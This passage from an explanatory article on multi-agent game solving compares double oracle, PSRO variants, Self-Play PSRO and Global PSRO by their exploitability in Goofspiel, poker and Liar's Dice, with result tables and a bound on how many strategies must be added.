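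| Liar's Dice, 5 sides | 0.333 | 0.249 | 0.248 | 0.104 |

Full historical weights did better than equal weights in the two poker and Goofspiel rows with exact oracles, but worse when the oracle made random moves. The paper suggests that full weights rely too heavily on early, noisy responses. Full weights also did worse in Colonel Blotto, even with an exact oracle.

Plain double oracle had the lowest exploitability wherever the researchers ran it. Dinh and colleagues found the opposite in 15 other games, but they counted weight updates, and their double oracle solved each restricted game with multiplicative weights, which can take thousands of updates. A linear program quickly solves a restricted game with 200 strategies per player and exact payoffs. If each best response requires days of training, counting best responses is more informative. Even by that count, Dinh and colleagues reported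 that Online Double Oracle did better in poker than the double oracle and PSRO methods they tested, so the result also depends on how each study implements the methods.

The ranking can also change with the quality measure. In Goofspiel, the average mixture was less exploitable with the best discount (0.113) than with full historical weights (0.130). But when the researchers solved the final restricted games exactly, the equilibrium from the full-weight search was less exploitable (0.181) than the one from the discounted search (0.238). These equilibrium figures are still not the population exploitability, because a restricted equilibrium need not be the least exploitable mixture, and in both searches the average mixture was less exploitable.

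### Testing what a strategy adds to the set

All these methods choose a mixture and add a response to it, without checking whether another strategy would improve the set more. The best possible addition is an equilibrium strategy of the full game, since the set would then support an exact answer, but finding one is the problem these methods are meant to solve. *Toward Optimal Policy Population Growth in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Lanier and colleagues, 2024) proposes Self-Play PSRO, which adds an approximation of such a strategy.

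In each round, Self-Play PSRO adds the usual best response and a second policy that it trains against the opponent's current best response. It averages the second policy over the round, so that policy can randomise, which helps when equilibria mix many strategies. In guess-the-string, one policy that picks each of the 1,024 strings with equal probability replaces 1,024 deterministic policies. In experiments on Leduc poker, Liar's Dice and other games, Self-Play PSRO often converged much faster than PSRO and Anytime PSRO, without extra training games.

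Global PSRO, the method of Zhang and colleagues, instead compares several candidates by their effect on population exploitability. Each round has three steps:

1. Choose several mixtures over the restricted set, one from a standard meta-solver and the rest at random, and train a response to each.
2. For each response, estimate the population exploitability of the set with that response added. This uses the same joint training of mixture and opponent as Anytime PSRO.
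3. Add the response with the best score, along with the opponent that the estimate trained against the enlarged set.

In the game with D, E and F, the search starts with D, whose only best response is F. The least exploitable mixture of D and F plays D 41% of the time, and E and F both earn 1.22 against it. If the evaluation step returns E, the set contains the equilibrium after one round.

One neural network takes the mixture as an input and learns all the responses, and a second network learns all the opponents. This saves computation, but the estimates can be wrong. A candidate may seem to give a good strategy set even when the estimated mixture hardly uses it, so the score penalizes candidates that receive little probability.

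The extra information can help with the hard games in which any rule based only on restricted payoffs may need N − 1 additions. For a family of such games whose equilibrium uses S strategies, Zhang and colleagues prove that an exact version of their method with K mixtures needs on average at most

2 + 2S / (1 − (1 − c)^(K−1))

additions, where c depends on the game. For S = 1 and c = 0.01, this is about 25 additions with 10 mixtures and about 5 with 100. If c is tiny, random mixtures rarely lead to the missing strategy and the bound becomes large. The result assumes exact best responses and exact population exploitability.

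Zhang and colleagues gave all methods the same number of simulated moves, including those Global PSRO used for candidates and their evaluation. The table gives the estimated population exploitability in 13-card Goofspiel, averaged over the two players. NeuPL is a version of PSRO that stores all policies in one network.

| Method | 19.2 million moves | 38.4 million | 76.8 million | 153.6 million |
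|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.160 | 0.056 | 0.046 |
| PSRO, restricted equilibrium | 0.579 | 0.411 | 0.284 | 0.193 |
| PSRO, α-Rank | 0.459 | 0.292 | 0.188 | 0.178 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0.191 |
| NeuPL, α-Rank | 0.244 | 0.212 | 0.169 | 0.132 |

Global PSRO reached 0.160 with a quarter of the largest budget, while PSRO with restricted equilibria and Anytime PSRO did not reach that level with all of it. Anytime PSRO was well ahead of PSRO with restricted equilibria at first, but the two were level by the end. NeuPL had the lowest figure at the smallest budget, so the best method also depends on when the experimenter has to stop. Each average comes from four runs. The estimates can err in either direction because they rely on trained opponents, which may miss weaknesses, and on mixtures that may not be the best available.

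In Kuhn poker, PSRO with restricted equilibria did as well as Global PSRO or slightly better. Zhang and colleagues expected this, because the restricted game quickly becomes almost the whole game. In the larger games, choosing randomly among the same candidates instead of using the selection step removed much of the improvement, which suggests that testing the candidates matters more than training many of them.
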